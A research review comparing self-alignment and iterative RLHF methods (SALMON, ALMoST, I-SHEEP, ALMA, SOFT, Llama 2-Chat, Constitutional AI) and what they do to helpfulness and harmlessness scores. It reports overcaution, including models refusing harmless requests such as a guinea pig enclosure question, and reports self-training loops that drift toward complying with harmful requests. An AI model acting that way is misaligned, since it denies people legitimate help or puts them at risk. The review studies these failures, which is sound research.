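In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) added reinforcement learning to this approach. They wanted to show that AI feedback could replace human feedback even when training starts from a base model. Earlier work of this kind, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, had started from models already trained with RLHF. The *SALMON* assistant, Dromedary-2, started as the LLaMA-2-70B base model and was trained with an improved version of SELF-ALIGN before the reinforcement learning.

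An ordinary reward model scores an answer given only the prompt. SALMON's reward model also takes a list of written principles as input, so developers can change what it rewards by editing the list. To create training data for it, the researchers showed the partly trained assistant two answers, A and B, and had it choose the better one under a single principle *p*. The strength of the preference is

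$$s_p = \log P(\text{A} \mid p) - \log P(\text{B} \mid p),$$

averaged over both orders of presentation to cancel any bias towards the first or second position. Each training example for the reward model then combines several principles, some of them deliberately reversed. The principle with the largest difference between the answers decides which one counts as better.

In an example from the paper, answer A scores 2 for concision, 3 for ethics and 6 for specificity, while answer B scores 1, 5 and 5. Ethics has the largest difference, and it favours B. But the ethical principle is reversed here, so the reward model learns to prefer A, the less ethical answer.

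Sun and colleagues found that reversed principles helped the reward model apply prohibitions. The researchers added a sentence of self-praise to a set of comparisons, and the reward model chose correctly only 17.3% of the time under ordinary helpful principles, but 89.8% of the time with a principle telling the assistant not to comment on its own answers. This flexibility also means that whether the reward model rewards safe answers depends on the principles developers supply during reinforcement learning. For Dromedary-2, the researchers sampled three principles per prompt and made the ethical one more likely on red-teaming prompts.

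In a separate experiment to test harmlessness, Sun and colleagues applied SALMON to the LLaMA-2 base model without the SELF-ALIGN stage. They tried different sets of principles and used the same HHH test as for the first Dromedary.

| Model | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B (base) | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Dromedary (final) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA-2-70B (base) | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-70B with SALMON, helpful principles | 0.88 | 0.92 |
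| LLaMA-2-70B with SALMON, harmless principles | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-70B | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Without further training, the LLaMA-2 base model matched the finished Dromedary on harmlessness. Perhaps LLaMA-2 had learned more about harm during pretraining, or the test is too easy to separate good models. Either way, a score of 0.91 alone can't show that self-alignment made a model safe.

SALMON with harmless principles scored about one question above the base model and about one below LLaMA-2-Chat, so none of these differences is reliable. The pattern at least fits the expected conflict between the two goals, since each set of principles improved its own target and lowered the other score. LLaMA-2-Chat did well on both. Sun and colleagues suggest that Meta's special safety training explains its lead, or that their prompts, taken from ordinary user conversations, contained too few attacks.

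Self-judgement did worse on a harder test, which used pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset in which people had marked the less harmful one. Before its reinforcement learning, Dromedary-2 was prompted to choose the more harmless answer and agreed with people on only 54.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Meta's safety reward model, which was trained on human judgements, agreed on 74.7%.

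SALMON's final reward model scored 71.2% under harmless principles, much better than the assistant's own judgement. But it had first trained on 160,000 human preferences from HH-RLHF, and it already scored 70.3% before training on any self-generated comparisons. Most of its ability to judge harm therefore seems to have come from people. The test pairs come from the same dataset, which favours a model trained on it, and testing a reward model trained only on self-generated comparisons would show more clearly how much the human preferences contributed. Even so, the paper's comparison of human supervision is misleading, because it lists Dromedary-2 as using six demonstrations and no preference annotations.

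Dromedary-2 also took its prompts from existing collections, including 90,000 from ShareGPT, a site where users share chatbot conversations. The researchers kept only the users' opening questions, so the ShareGPT data added no text from an aligned model. They took a sixth worked example from FastChat, the project behind Vicuna. They also rewarded longer answers to general questions, partly because the assistant sometimes failed to identify the more helpful answer when comparing answers. This length bonus could work against short refusals, though the ethical principle would have the opposite effect.

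The paper's main claim of success is about usefulness. Dromedary-2 scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.9 for LLaMA-2-Chat, although LLaMA-2-Chat did better on AlpacaEval. Sun and colleagues also say that SALMON can reduce over-refusal. They removed the safety principles and trained LLaMA-2-Chat further, which raised its MT-Bench score from 6.88 to 6.95. That increase doesn't measure how many needless refusals disappeared or whether the model became more willing to answer harmful requests.

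### ALMoST and preferences without a judge

If a base model is a poor judge, preferences can instead come from the rule of thumb that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt usually gives a better answer. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) used this rule in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*. They had five combinations of LLaMA model and prompt answer each question, then ranked the answers by which combination had produced them. Answers from a 30-billion-parameter model with three carefully written conversations in its prompt ranked first, and answers from a 7-billion-parameter model with one example ranked last.

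After filtering, about 13,000 comparisons remained for training a reward model. The 30B model then wrote both the user and assistant turns of simulated conversations, with the reward model selecting the best of four candidate answers at each assistant turn. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 20,000 of these conversations, then applied reinforcement learning against the same reward model to produce ALMoST.

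The rule of thumb makes more sense for helpfulness than for safety. A larger base model is likely to write a clearer recipe, but it may also write clearer instructions for something dangerous. The filters could make this worse. Kim and colleagues removed questions containing bad words, which probably left fewer harmful requests to learn from. They also discarded answers with phrases such as "I don't know" and excluded many comparisons in which the preferred answer was short, so brief refusals would have been less likely to remain in the data.

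The results are consistent with this worry. The percentages below come from the same HHH questions, but they aren't comparable with the Dromedary scores because Kim and colleagues used their own prompts and much smaller models.

| Model | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 53.4% | 71.2% |
| ALMoST-7B after SFT | 56.9% | 79.7% |
| ALMoST-7B after reinforcement learning | 60.3% | 81.4% |
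| ALMoST reward model | 67.2% | 74.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 89.7% | 78.0% |

ALMoST had the highest helpful score of the models compared, including the larger Vicuna, but its harmless score was only about 10 points better than guessing. The reward model was better than the assistant at picking the harmless answer, so some of what the reward model had learned didn't carry over to the assistant. Kim and colleagues also checked the reward model against human preferences, but only on comparisons about helpfulness.

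ALMoST used no text from an aligned model, but it relied on human input, including ten seed questions, 20,000 pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange for filtering, and a prompt from Anthropic containing 14 human-written conversations that demonstrate helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Kim and colleagues rewrote some of those conversations to make the assistant's answers longer and more faithful to the request.

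Rewriting the prompt improved the assistant more than adding a reward model did. An assistant trained on conversations generated with Anthropic's original prompt and no reward model beat Alpaca in 15% of GPT-4's comparisons. Switching to the rewritten prompt, which used a few conversations that people had edited by hand, raised this to 40%, and adding the reward model raised it to 54.3%. This is one of the few places where any of the three projects isolated a cause.

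## Self-alignment of a base model over repeated rounds

If training on its own answers improves a base model, the improved model should write better answers, and training on those could improve it further. Three projects from 2024, I-SHEEP, ALMA and Step-On-Feet Tuning (SOFT), repeated this process for up to ten rounds. All three made base models more helpful, at least at first. Only SOFT tracked harmlessness from round to round, using a small multiple-choice test.

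### The I-SHEEP loop

Liang and colleagues begin with a base model and seed tasks from Self-Instruct. Each round then has five steps:

1. The latest model, *M_t*, reads a few seed tasks and writes new prompts. In the first round, *M_0* is the base model itself.
2. *M_t* answers the prompts without any worked examples.
3. *M_t* scores each answer from 1 to 10 for quality and for adherence to the instruction.
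4. Simple rules remove malformed or repetitive pairs, and a threshold removes pairs with low scores.
5. SFT on the remaining pairs turns the original base model into *M_{t+1}*, which begins the next round.

If *s_t*(*x*, *y*) is the score that *M_t* gives to its answer *y* to the prompt *x*, and *C* is the threshold, the last two steps are

$$D_t = \{(x,y) : s_t(x,y) > C\}, \qquad M_{t+1} = \mathrm{SFT}(M_{\text{base}},\, D_t).$$

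In the main experiments, the model generated 10,000 pairs per round, and the threshold was 8. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. A round with a 72-billion-parameter model took about four hours on eight GPUs.

Self-scoring helped. After three rounds, the largest Qwen-1.5 model followed every instruction in 37.5% of IFEval prompts when it trained without self-scoring. Scoring for quality alone gave 37.7%, scoring for adherence alone gave 39.9%, and using both gave at least 41%. Adherence was therefore the more useful score, but it is also the one more likely to reject a refusal. (The quality rubric in the main experiments favours short, clear answers, so a brief refusal wouldn't lose marks on every count.)

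Liang and colleagues also tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the model. With that filter, IFEval accuracy fell from 36.6% to 33.3% over three rounds, so the model's confidence in its answers was a poor substitute for explicitly judging them.

### Gains and losses over six rounds

The table shows the results for Qwen-1.5 72B. The IFEval column gives the strict score, the percentage of prompts for which an answer met every instruction. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

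| Training | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | IFEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | – | 58.1 |
| Single pass, no self-scoring | 5.26 | 7.82 | 33.64 | 71.3 |
| Round 1 | 6.64 | 6.43 | 35.67 | 60.8 |
| Round 2 | 9.06 | 7.90 | 37.34 | 61.6 |
| Round 3 | 10.51 | 7.97 | 41.22 | 62.0 |
| Round 4 | 11.22 | 5.45 | 42.14 | 70.4 |
| Round 5 | 11.83 | 5.62 | 44.55 | 70.1 |
| Round 6 | 11.60 | 5.75 | 42.33 | 70.0 |

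Scores on AlpacaEval and IFEval rose for five rounds, then fell slightly. Liang and colleagues report a 24% improvement on MT-Bench, from 6.43 to 7.97, but the unusually low score in round 1 makes the gain look larger than it is. A single pass with no self-scoring had already reached 7.82.

The MT-Bench score then fell sharply in round 4, mostly because of the second turn of each conversation. The first-turn score fell from 8.34 to 7.43 and the second-turn score from 7.60 to 3.48. Liang and colleagues suggest that the model got worse at follow-up questions because its training data contained only single exchanges. That can't be the whole explanation, since the models from rounds 2 and 3 were also trained only on single exchanges and did well on the second turn. The TriviaQA score rose by eight points in the same round, so something else may have changed between rounds 3 and 4. A weak second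 turn could matter for safety too, because a user whose request the model has refused can try again.

The smaller models, with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters, improved on IFEval for two rounds, and the 32B model improved for three. All of them also lost factual knowledge. The 1.8B model's TriviaQA score fell from 31.2 to 19.4 after one round, then to 16.9 and 12.5. The switch from a plain prompt to a chat format could explain part of the first drop, but not the later ones. The same model's AlpacaEval score rose from 1.51 to 2.30, so anyone who looked only at that benchmark would have seen steady progress.

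The loss of knowledge fits Song and colleagues' finding that models can barely check their own trivia answers. A small model writes many false statements, its judge fails to filter them out, and the next model learns them.

The choice of base model also made a large difference. After its first round, Llama 3 70B scored only 9.4% on the strict IFEval measure, compared with 35.7% for Qwen-1.5 72B. Liang and colleagues report that Llama 3 kept improving in later rounds.

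Liang and colleagues report no safety benchmark results, but they warn that synthetic data may intensify biases and harmful content, and that their filtering can't remove all of it.

### Why restarting from the base model worked better

Liang and colleagues compared several ways of using 30,000 generated pairs with Qwen-1.5 72B. They spread the pairs over three rounds or generated them all at once, and varied the weights and data in each round.

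| Method | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds, base weights, latest data only | 10.51 | 7.97 | 41.22 |
| Three rounds, latest weights, latest data only | 8.45 | 7.82 | 38.63 |
| Three rounds, base weights, data from all rounds | 7.51 | 7.94 | 37.52 |
| One pass with 30,000 pairs | 6.53 | 7.75 | 38.08 |

Restarting from the base weights with the latest data gave the best result on all three benchmarks. Liang and colleagues don't explain why, but Yasunaga and colleagues, who also restart from the base model in ALMA, suggest that the latest model may have overfitted to its training data and lost some of the base model's knowledge. If training continues from that model, its faults carry over through both its weights and the answers it generates. After a restart, they can carry over only through the answers, where the filter may remove them.

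Adding data from earlier rounds probably hurt performance because the first models wrote worse answers. The single pass scored lowest on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which suggests that data quality mattered more than quantity. However, the published training settings cap each run at 3,000 examples, so the larger single pass may not have trained on much more data than one ordinary round. The ranking was also different one round earlier, when continuing from the latest weights scored 38.5 on IFEval and restarting scored 37.3.

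Restarting each round from the same base weights can't repair the training data, and the 1.8B model still lost knowledge in every round. The same limit applies to safety, because a model restarted from base weights has to relearn how to refuse in every round and can learn only from the refusals that pass the filter. Restarting from an aligned model would instead restore its original safety training each time.

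*Language Models as Continuous Self-Evolving Data Engineers* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reran I-SHEEP on Qwen2-7B and on its aligned version, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Both models were first fine-tuned on 8,816 seed examples, so neither run started from a raw base model. The base version improved more but didn't catch up with the aligned one. Its average across six benchmarks rose from 64.6 to 67.1 at its best, with a dip in round 3, while the aligned version's average rose from 67.5 to 68.7 in the first round and then declined.

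The base version's accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 61.0% to 78.5%, while its scores on the other five benchmarks all fell slightly. The aligned version had started at 79.8% in maths, so the base version mostly gained a skill that the aligned one already had.

Wang and colleagues' own method, LANCE, did better on both models, averaging 68.2 with the base version and 69.2 with the aligned one. LANCE combines SFT with DPO, and the model writes deliberately flawed answers as the rejected half of each pair. Safety is one of the principles the model uses to review its data, but Wang and colleagues didn't run a safety benchmark either.

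### ALMA's larger search

Yasunaga and colleagues used far more computation in each round. They applied ALMA to Llama 3 8B Base and aimed to match Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta built from the same base.

**Prompts.** The base model reads three to five seed prompts and writes a new one, and repeating this produces 100 million different prompts. Common requests, such as plans for a short trip, dominate the collection, so a clustering algorithm sorts the prompts into a million groups. Each round takes one unused prompt from each of 50,000 groups. This method gave an average benchmark score of 7.89, compared with 7.79 for random sampling. It could also help rare harmful requests reach the training data, because a small group counts as much as a large one, but Yasunaga and colleagues don't report how many prompts were harmful.

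The system samples 200 answers to each prompt, or 10 million per round, and a judge keeps one per prompt. Two early models from the initial supervised fine-tuning write two-thirds of the answers, and the latest model writes the rest. The latest model's answers were better on the whole, but using it alone led to more invented facts. Mixing the models raised the MT-Bench score only slightly, from 7.53 with the latest model alone to 7.55.

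**Scores.** With 200 candidates, many would tie for the top whole-number score on the judge's scale of 0 to 10, so ALMA uses the probability *P*(*k*) that the judge assigns to each possible score *k*:

$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,P(k).$$

Suppose the judge gives one answer a 20% chance of scoring 8, a 50% chance of scoring 9 and a 30% chance of scoring 10, for an average of 9.1. Another answer with chances of 40%, 50% and 10% averages 8.7. Both would receive a 9 if scores were whole numbers, but the averages show which one the judge rates higher.

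**Training.** Each round of ALMA fine-tunes the original base model on the seed data and the selected answers from every round so far. In I-SHEEP, keeping the older data made the results worse. ALMA's early data may do less harm because its first models had already learned from 5,000 good examples and the judge chose each answer from 200 candidates.

The table gives average scores across five benchmarks. GPT-4o and a reward model called Armo graded the answers separately.

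| Model | GPT-4o score | Armo score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base, with three examples in its prompt | 4.00 | 3.95 |
| After SFT on the 5,000 seed examples | 7.94 | 7.78 |
| After ten further rounds | 8.22 | 8.34 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8.25 | 8.41 |

ALMA very nearly matched the official chat model. Their scores were also close on AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of the benchmark that corrects for answer length (22.8% and 22.9%). But ordinary SFT on the seed examples accounted for 93% of the improvement in the GPT-4o score. The ten rounds of self-alignment closed about nine-tenths of the small remaining gap.

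Yasunaga and colleagues took those 5,000 examples from an open dataset called Daring-Anteater. They describe the answers as human-labeled but don't explain who or what wrote them. If an aligned model wrote some of the answers, ALMA isn't alignment from scratch in the strict sense, and that model is partly responsible for the largest gain. Yasunaga and colleagues also had outside help from Armo, whose scores they used while developing the method.

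ALMA's Armo score rose in every round that Yasunaga and colleagues list, without the early decline seen in I-SHEEP's smaller models. It went from 7.78 after the initial SFT, which counts as the first round, to 8.20 in the sixth, and ended at 8.34. More rounds weren't always better, since with the same total number of sampled answers, fifteen rounds of 133 answers per prompt finished at 8.13 and five rounds of 400 finished at 8.17.

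### Recognising a safe answer and giving one

None of ALMA's five benchmarks tests safety, and Yasunaga and colleagues leave deeper study of safety to future work. The closest they come is testing the judge on RewardBench, which checks whether a judge scores the better of two answers higher and includes a part on safety.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with three examples, whole-number scores | 0.492 | 0.627 |
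| Fine-tuned on 4,000 human ratings, whole-number scores | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| Same model, averaged scores | 0.846 | 0.870 |
| After further training on its own judgements | 0.863 | 0.870 |

Most of the safety improvement came from averaging the scores, which involved no new training. The fine-tuned judge could evidently already distinguish many safe answers from unsafe ones, but whole-number scores hid the difference, probably because they produced ties.

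This is a surprisingly good result for a judge whose instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail but don't mention harm. The human raters' guidelines gave the lowest score to an answer with no "helpful or correct information", which could easily describe a refusal. Perhaps the base model had learned from its pretraining text that people disapprove of harmful answers, and this influenced how it judged quality.

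A good judge doesn't guarantee a safe model, because it can select a safe answer only if the model writes one. If 1% of a model's answers to a dangerous prompt are safe, 200 samples have an 87% chance of containing at least one safe answer. If 0.1% are safe, the chance is 18%.

The safe answer must then outscore all the others, whereas in RewardBench the judge compares it with just one. Suppose that 199 of the 200 answers are harmful and that the judge scores a harmful answer above the safe one in 13% of comparisons. On average, about 26 harmful answers would outscore the safe one. Unless the judge's mistakes are concentrated on a few prompts, the safe answer would rarely come first.

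If dangerous prompts are rare in the training data, the model learns little about handling them, even when the judge always picks the best draft. The finished model also answers users directly, without a judge to choose among 200 drafts. Testing whether ALMA is safe would require sending harmful requests to the finished model and comparing its answers with those of Llama 3 Instruct.

### SOFT and the choice of data generator

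*Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024) tests whether a pretrained model writes better alignment data before or after it is aligned. The researchers gave LLaMA-2-7B worked examples, had it answer 3,000 prompts and fine-tuned it on the answers. They then gave the original and fine-tuned versions the same worked examples and compared what they wrote. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned version on 55% of AlpacaEval prompts. On the 80 questions in Vicuna Bench, the fine-tuned version won 42, tied 8 and lost 30.

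These margins are small, but they favour using the partly aligned model to write the next round's data. "Aligned" here means only that the model had been through one round of self-alignment, with no separate safety training.

SOFT takes its prompts and principles from the Dromedary project. In every round, it repeats Dromedary's main step, in which the model writes answers using worked examples and is then trained on those answers without the examples. Unlike I-SHEEP and ALMA, SOFT continues training from the latest weights.

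The first version also used Dromedary's five fixed examples. Two of them contained the stock "As an AI language model" reply, which had spread to 60.4% of the model's responses after three rounds. When asked how to build a guinea pig enclosure, the model replied that it lacked specific information and asked for more details. It also declined to act as an English teacher. A low attack success rate would mean little for a model that also turns down harmless requests.

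The researchers then drew examples at random from a pool of 48, only five of which showed refusals. This cut the share of refusals to 23.4%, which is still high for ordinary prompts. ChatGPT wrote about half of the pool, and people revised it, so the improved version of SOFT isn't strictly alignment from scratch.

With the larger pool, performance improved for three to five rounds and then declined. In the seven-round experiment, the MT-Bench score rose from 4.26 to 4.52 in the second round and fell to 3.43 in the sixth, before recovering slightly to 3.71. According to the researchers, early rounds help because a model answers better with examples than without them, and training teaches it to write those better answers without examples. Once it can do so, further rounds only train it on what it would have written anyway, and its answers become shorter and less varied.

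Multiple-choice scores held up better than the quality of written answers. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, for example, rose from 0.378 to 0.448 over the same seven rounds. The researchers suggest that a narrower range of outputs can help a model pick one correct option but hurts it when it has to write an informative answer. The SOFT harmlessness scores also come from a multiple-choice test, the HHH questions used for Dromedary, so they may not reflect how harmless the model's written answers are.

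| Starting model | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B base, round 1 to round 7 | 0.603 → 0.586 | 0.695 → 0.780 |
| Same, with easier prompts first | 0.603 → 0.672 | 0.695 → 0.780 |
| LLaMA-2-13B base, round 1 to round 5 | 0.706 → 0.638 | 0.746 → 0.763 |
| Same, with easier prompts first | 0.706 → 0.656 | 0.746 → 0.814 |
| LLaMA-2-7B already aligned with DPO, before training to round 3 | 0.879 → 0.758 | 0.746 → 0.677 |

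Helpfulness rose in all four base-model experiments, while harmlessness fell in three of them. Each change in harmlessness was about four questions at most, too few to conclude that repeated rounds make a base model less safe. But harmlessness showed no sign of improving along with helpfulness, except perhaps in the 7B model that began with easier prompts.

The last row comes from a brief experiment with Tülu 2, a model that other researchers had already aligned. It became less harmless in each of three rounds, losing six or seven questions in total. The SOFT researchers say it had little to gain from the method because it already answered about as well without examples as with them. Self-alignment weakened the effect of the earlier safety training, but the model's final harmless score of 0.758 was still higher than either base model reached in any round.

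### Lost variety in later rounds

Work from 2025 and 2026 has found similar rises and falls, mostly in reasoning tasks. *Better, Faster* (2026) tests two methods, STaR and ReST-EM, in which a model trains on its own solutions. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B improved at first, then declined within five rounds. The paper suggests that the model overfitted to questions it found easy, since those supply most of the usable solutions. A version that collected more difficult examples kept improving, but by less each round.

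In R-Zero, a model trains on problems it sets for itself. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that the base model Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 49.1 on maths benchmarks after three rounds of R-Zero but fell to 42.9 by the fifth. The problems had become repetitive, sometimes testing the same skill in different words. R-Diverse penalises this repetition, and with that change the same model's average rose steadily to 52.6.

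*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) calls the general problem "selection-induced diversity collapse". Each time a model selects from its own answers, it narrows the range of answers it can choose from next time. A correct answer that most samples contradict may disappear before the model can learn that it was right. The proposed remedy, EVOL-RL, rewards answers that agree with the majority but gives extra credit for unusual reasoning.

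A model's first attempts can improve even as its answers become less varied, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reviews earlier work in which performance on unfamiliar problems also fell. A self-alignment loop could therefore improve a model's answers to plain harmful requests but leave it less prepared for unfamiliar safety problems, such as disguised requests and new kinds of attack.

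*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that repeated rounds reduce the influence of a poor starting model, so even a badly aligned model can improve without an excessive number of rounds. But if the starting model's influence fades, safety has to come from the signal that the model generates during training. A signal that measures only helpfulness wouldn't provide it, and could also weaken the safety training of a model that began well aligned.

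### Safety in later self-training loops

Recent experiments give some support to that concern. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studies a loop in which a model repeatedly learns from its own outputs. The models began to comply readily with harmful requests, but their scores on IFEval and a maths benchmark didn't fall. IFEval is one of the main benchmarks for I-SHEEP, so I-SHEEP's evaluation could have missed a similar change.

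The same paper found no such effect when the initial models were trained with ordinary SFT on the first teacher's answers. That setup is closer to a single pass than to I-SHEEP, which uses SFT but generates new answers in every round. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives a further reason not to assume that SFT is safe. In its experiments with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets and solves its own problems, the model's "safe rate" was 63.5% after reinforcement learning but 52.25% after SFT on the same kind of self-generated data.

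Preserving variety doesn't necessarily protect safety either. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) applied EVOL-RL and Absolute Zero to instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The models initially refused 96–99% of harmful requests. After 500 training steps they refused about 70–75%, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps. Self-training can therefore change a model's response to harmful requests even when its training tasks have nothing to do with harm. We can't infer from these results how I-SHEEP or ALMA would behave, because a raw base model has no safety training to lose.

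## Iterative training that starts from an aligned model

Iterative RLHF trains a model on its own answers, as the self-training loops do, but people keep comparing those answers. Developers can ask these people to look for harm as well as usefulness. Anthropic and Meta published detailed accounts of the process in 2022 and 2023. In later methods, the model does some or all of the judging.

The phrase "starting from an aligned model" is almost as imprecise as "from scratch". In some of these systems, the aligned model only writes or judges the training data, and the model being trained is a base model.

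### One round, step by step

A round of iterative RLHF needs a model that can already hold a conversation. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta built from its Llama 2 base models, reached that point through SFT. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe rounds that run roughly as follows:

1. An annotator writes a prompt. Annotators working on helpfulness ask for something useful, while those working on safety try to provoke a harmful answer.
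2. Two variants of the chat model answer. The annotator picks the better answer and records how much better it is.
3. Developers add the new comparisons to the old ones and train new reward models.
4. The latest chat model writes many answers to each prompt, and the reward models select the best.
5. SFT on the selected answers, sometimes followed by reinforcement learning, produces the next version.

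Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model struggled to learn both. During reinforcement learning, it combined them with the rule

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as risky or } R_{\text{safety}}(x,y)<0.15,\\ R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Clear bomb-making instructions might score well for helpfulness, but the rule ignores that score if the prompt has a safety tag or the answer's safety score is below a threshold. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all the unsafe answers. An unsafe answer that it missed could still earn a reward for being helpful if the prompt had no safety tag.

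The comparisons have to be renewed because a reward model is most accurate on answers like those it was trained on. As the chat model improves, its answers become less like the old data and harder to tell apart from one another. Meta's annotators increasingly marked the better answer as only negligibly better.

### Anthropic's weekly updates

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested repeated RLHF at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They started from a model that was only lightly aligned. To make it, they trained a 52-billion-parameter base model to answer as it would with a set of exemplary conversations in its prompt, a step called context distillation. They skipped SFT on human demonstrations. The resulting model performed about as well as the base model prompted with those conversations.

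Crowdworkers then talked to a series of models and chose between two answers at each turn. Those doing red-teaming tried to draw out harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two.

| Models that wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Same model, with a reward model choosing the best of several samples | 52,000 | 2,000 |
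| RLHF models, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The weekly updates therefore added no new human judgements about harm. In a controlled test, Bai and colleagues trained one model on 44,000 comparisons from the first row and another on the same number drawn from all three rows. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model, so the fresher data helped. But both models were trained only for helpfulness, so the experiment did not test whether repeated rounds improve safety.

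Including the red-teaming data did make a large difference. Models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other, so a judge that has learned only helpfulness may actively favour harmful answers. This is a worry for any self-alignment loop with a helpfulness rubric, but it isn't inevitable. ALMA's judge learned from ratings of helpfulness and accuracy and still picked the safer answer 87% of the time.

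Some of Anthropic's early models became too cautious and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed how they had collected the red-teaming data. Crowdworkers chose the more harmful answer and continued the conversation from it, so the models learned what to avoid but seldom saw a good reply to a dangerous request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

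Each weekly round trained a new model instead of continuing with the last one, so earlier models influenced later ones mainly through the data. The penalty for moving away from the reference model was so weak that Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. At the exact optimum of the penalised objective, the reward would therefore have overridden almost any initial preference. Training stopped well short of that optimum, and its early gains resembled those from selecting the best of several samples from the initial model. The starting point probably mattered because training didn't move the model very far from it, with or without a penalty.

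### Five versions of Llama 2-Chat

Touvron and colleagues at Meta used much more human data. Annotators supplied 27,540 prompts with answers for SFT, including a few thousand about safety. In 14 weekly batches, they then made 1,418,091 comparisons, almost nine times as many as in Anthropic's three sets combined. Meta used these comparisons to train five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

The Llama 2 paper mentions in passing that Meta was "always starting from the base model on each new RLHF version". If "base model" has its usual meaning here, Llama 2-Chat restarted from the base model in each round, as I-SHEEP and ALMA do. The previous chat model still shaped the next one by generating answers for its training. Meta also initialized its reward models from chat model checkpoints so that they would have the same knowledge as the chat model.

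RLHF-V3 was trained only on answers from RLHF-V2, and it became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed the problem by adding the best answers from all earlier versions. But in I-SHEEP, keeping old data lowered the scores. Perhaps old answers help only when the best ones can be identified reliably. Meta chose them using reward models trained on over a million human comparisons.

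**Changes in safety.** More than 350 red-teamers found that early models gave unsafe answers without any sign that the content was a problem. Slightly later models described the content as inappropriate but then provided it anyway, with a phrase like "With that said, here's how". The latest models had largely stopped doing this.

Meta also counted how many successful attacks each red-teamer wrote per hour. For the 7B model, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and training. On average, 90% of the attacks that had succeeded in earlier exercises failed against each new model.

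These are some of the best published figures on how safety changes over repeated rounds, but they have limits. Attacks per hour depends on the skill and persistence of the red-teamers and can't be converted into an attack success rate. The 90% figure may overstate the improvement because Meta used data from the exercises for training, so later models could have learned from the same attacks. People also wrote the attacks and judged the answers throughout, so the improvement can't be credited to self-alignment.

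To isolate the effect of safety data, Touvron and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they trained six models from the Llama 2 base weights. Each model was trained on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and a different share, from none to all, of about 100,000 safety examples. More safety data raised the average score from Meta's safety reward model and left the average helpfulness score about the same. Starting from base weights evidently did not prevent safety training from working when people supplied the data.

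Over-refusal also increased. The model trained on all the safety data wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but it refused a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

Llama 2-Chat also learned from its own safe answers, using a method similar to Dromedary's principle engraving. The model answered adversarial prompts after reading an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", and Meta then trained it on those answers with the instruction removed. But the instruction sometimes turned a good answer into a vague one full of generic concerns. Meta therefore kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it above the original, a check Dromedary couldn't make because it had no reward model trained on human preferences.

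### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's crowdworkers tended to reward evasive replies to harmful requests. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a model to explain its objections instead, using no human labels for harm. They wrote a "constitution" of about ten principles and had a model apply them.

The method began with a 52-billion-parameter model that RLHF had trained to be helpful but not harmless. One of the paper's examples asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi:

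1. The helpful model complies and names an app that will do it.
2. It reads an instruction to identify what is harmful in its answer, and replies that hacking is an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal.
3. It reads an instruction to remove the harmful content, and rewrites the answer to advise against hacking.
4. The critique and revision can repeat, with a randomly chosen principle each time.
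5. SFT on the final revisions trains a pretrained model that hasn't been through RLHF.

The model from step 5 then writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picks the better one according to a principle. A reward model is trained on these choices and on human comparisons about helpfulness, and it then guides reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues needed a model that followed instructions because "criticise your last answer" and "rewrite it" are instructions. A base model might respond to them by continuing the transcript with another question. According to the paper, any instruction-following model would do. The starting model did not refuse requests, and its first drafts were usually quite harmful, but it could correct them when told to.

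The supervised stage also prepared the model for reinforcement learning, which could reinforce objections to harmful requests only if the model sometimes made them.

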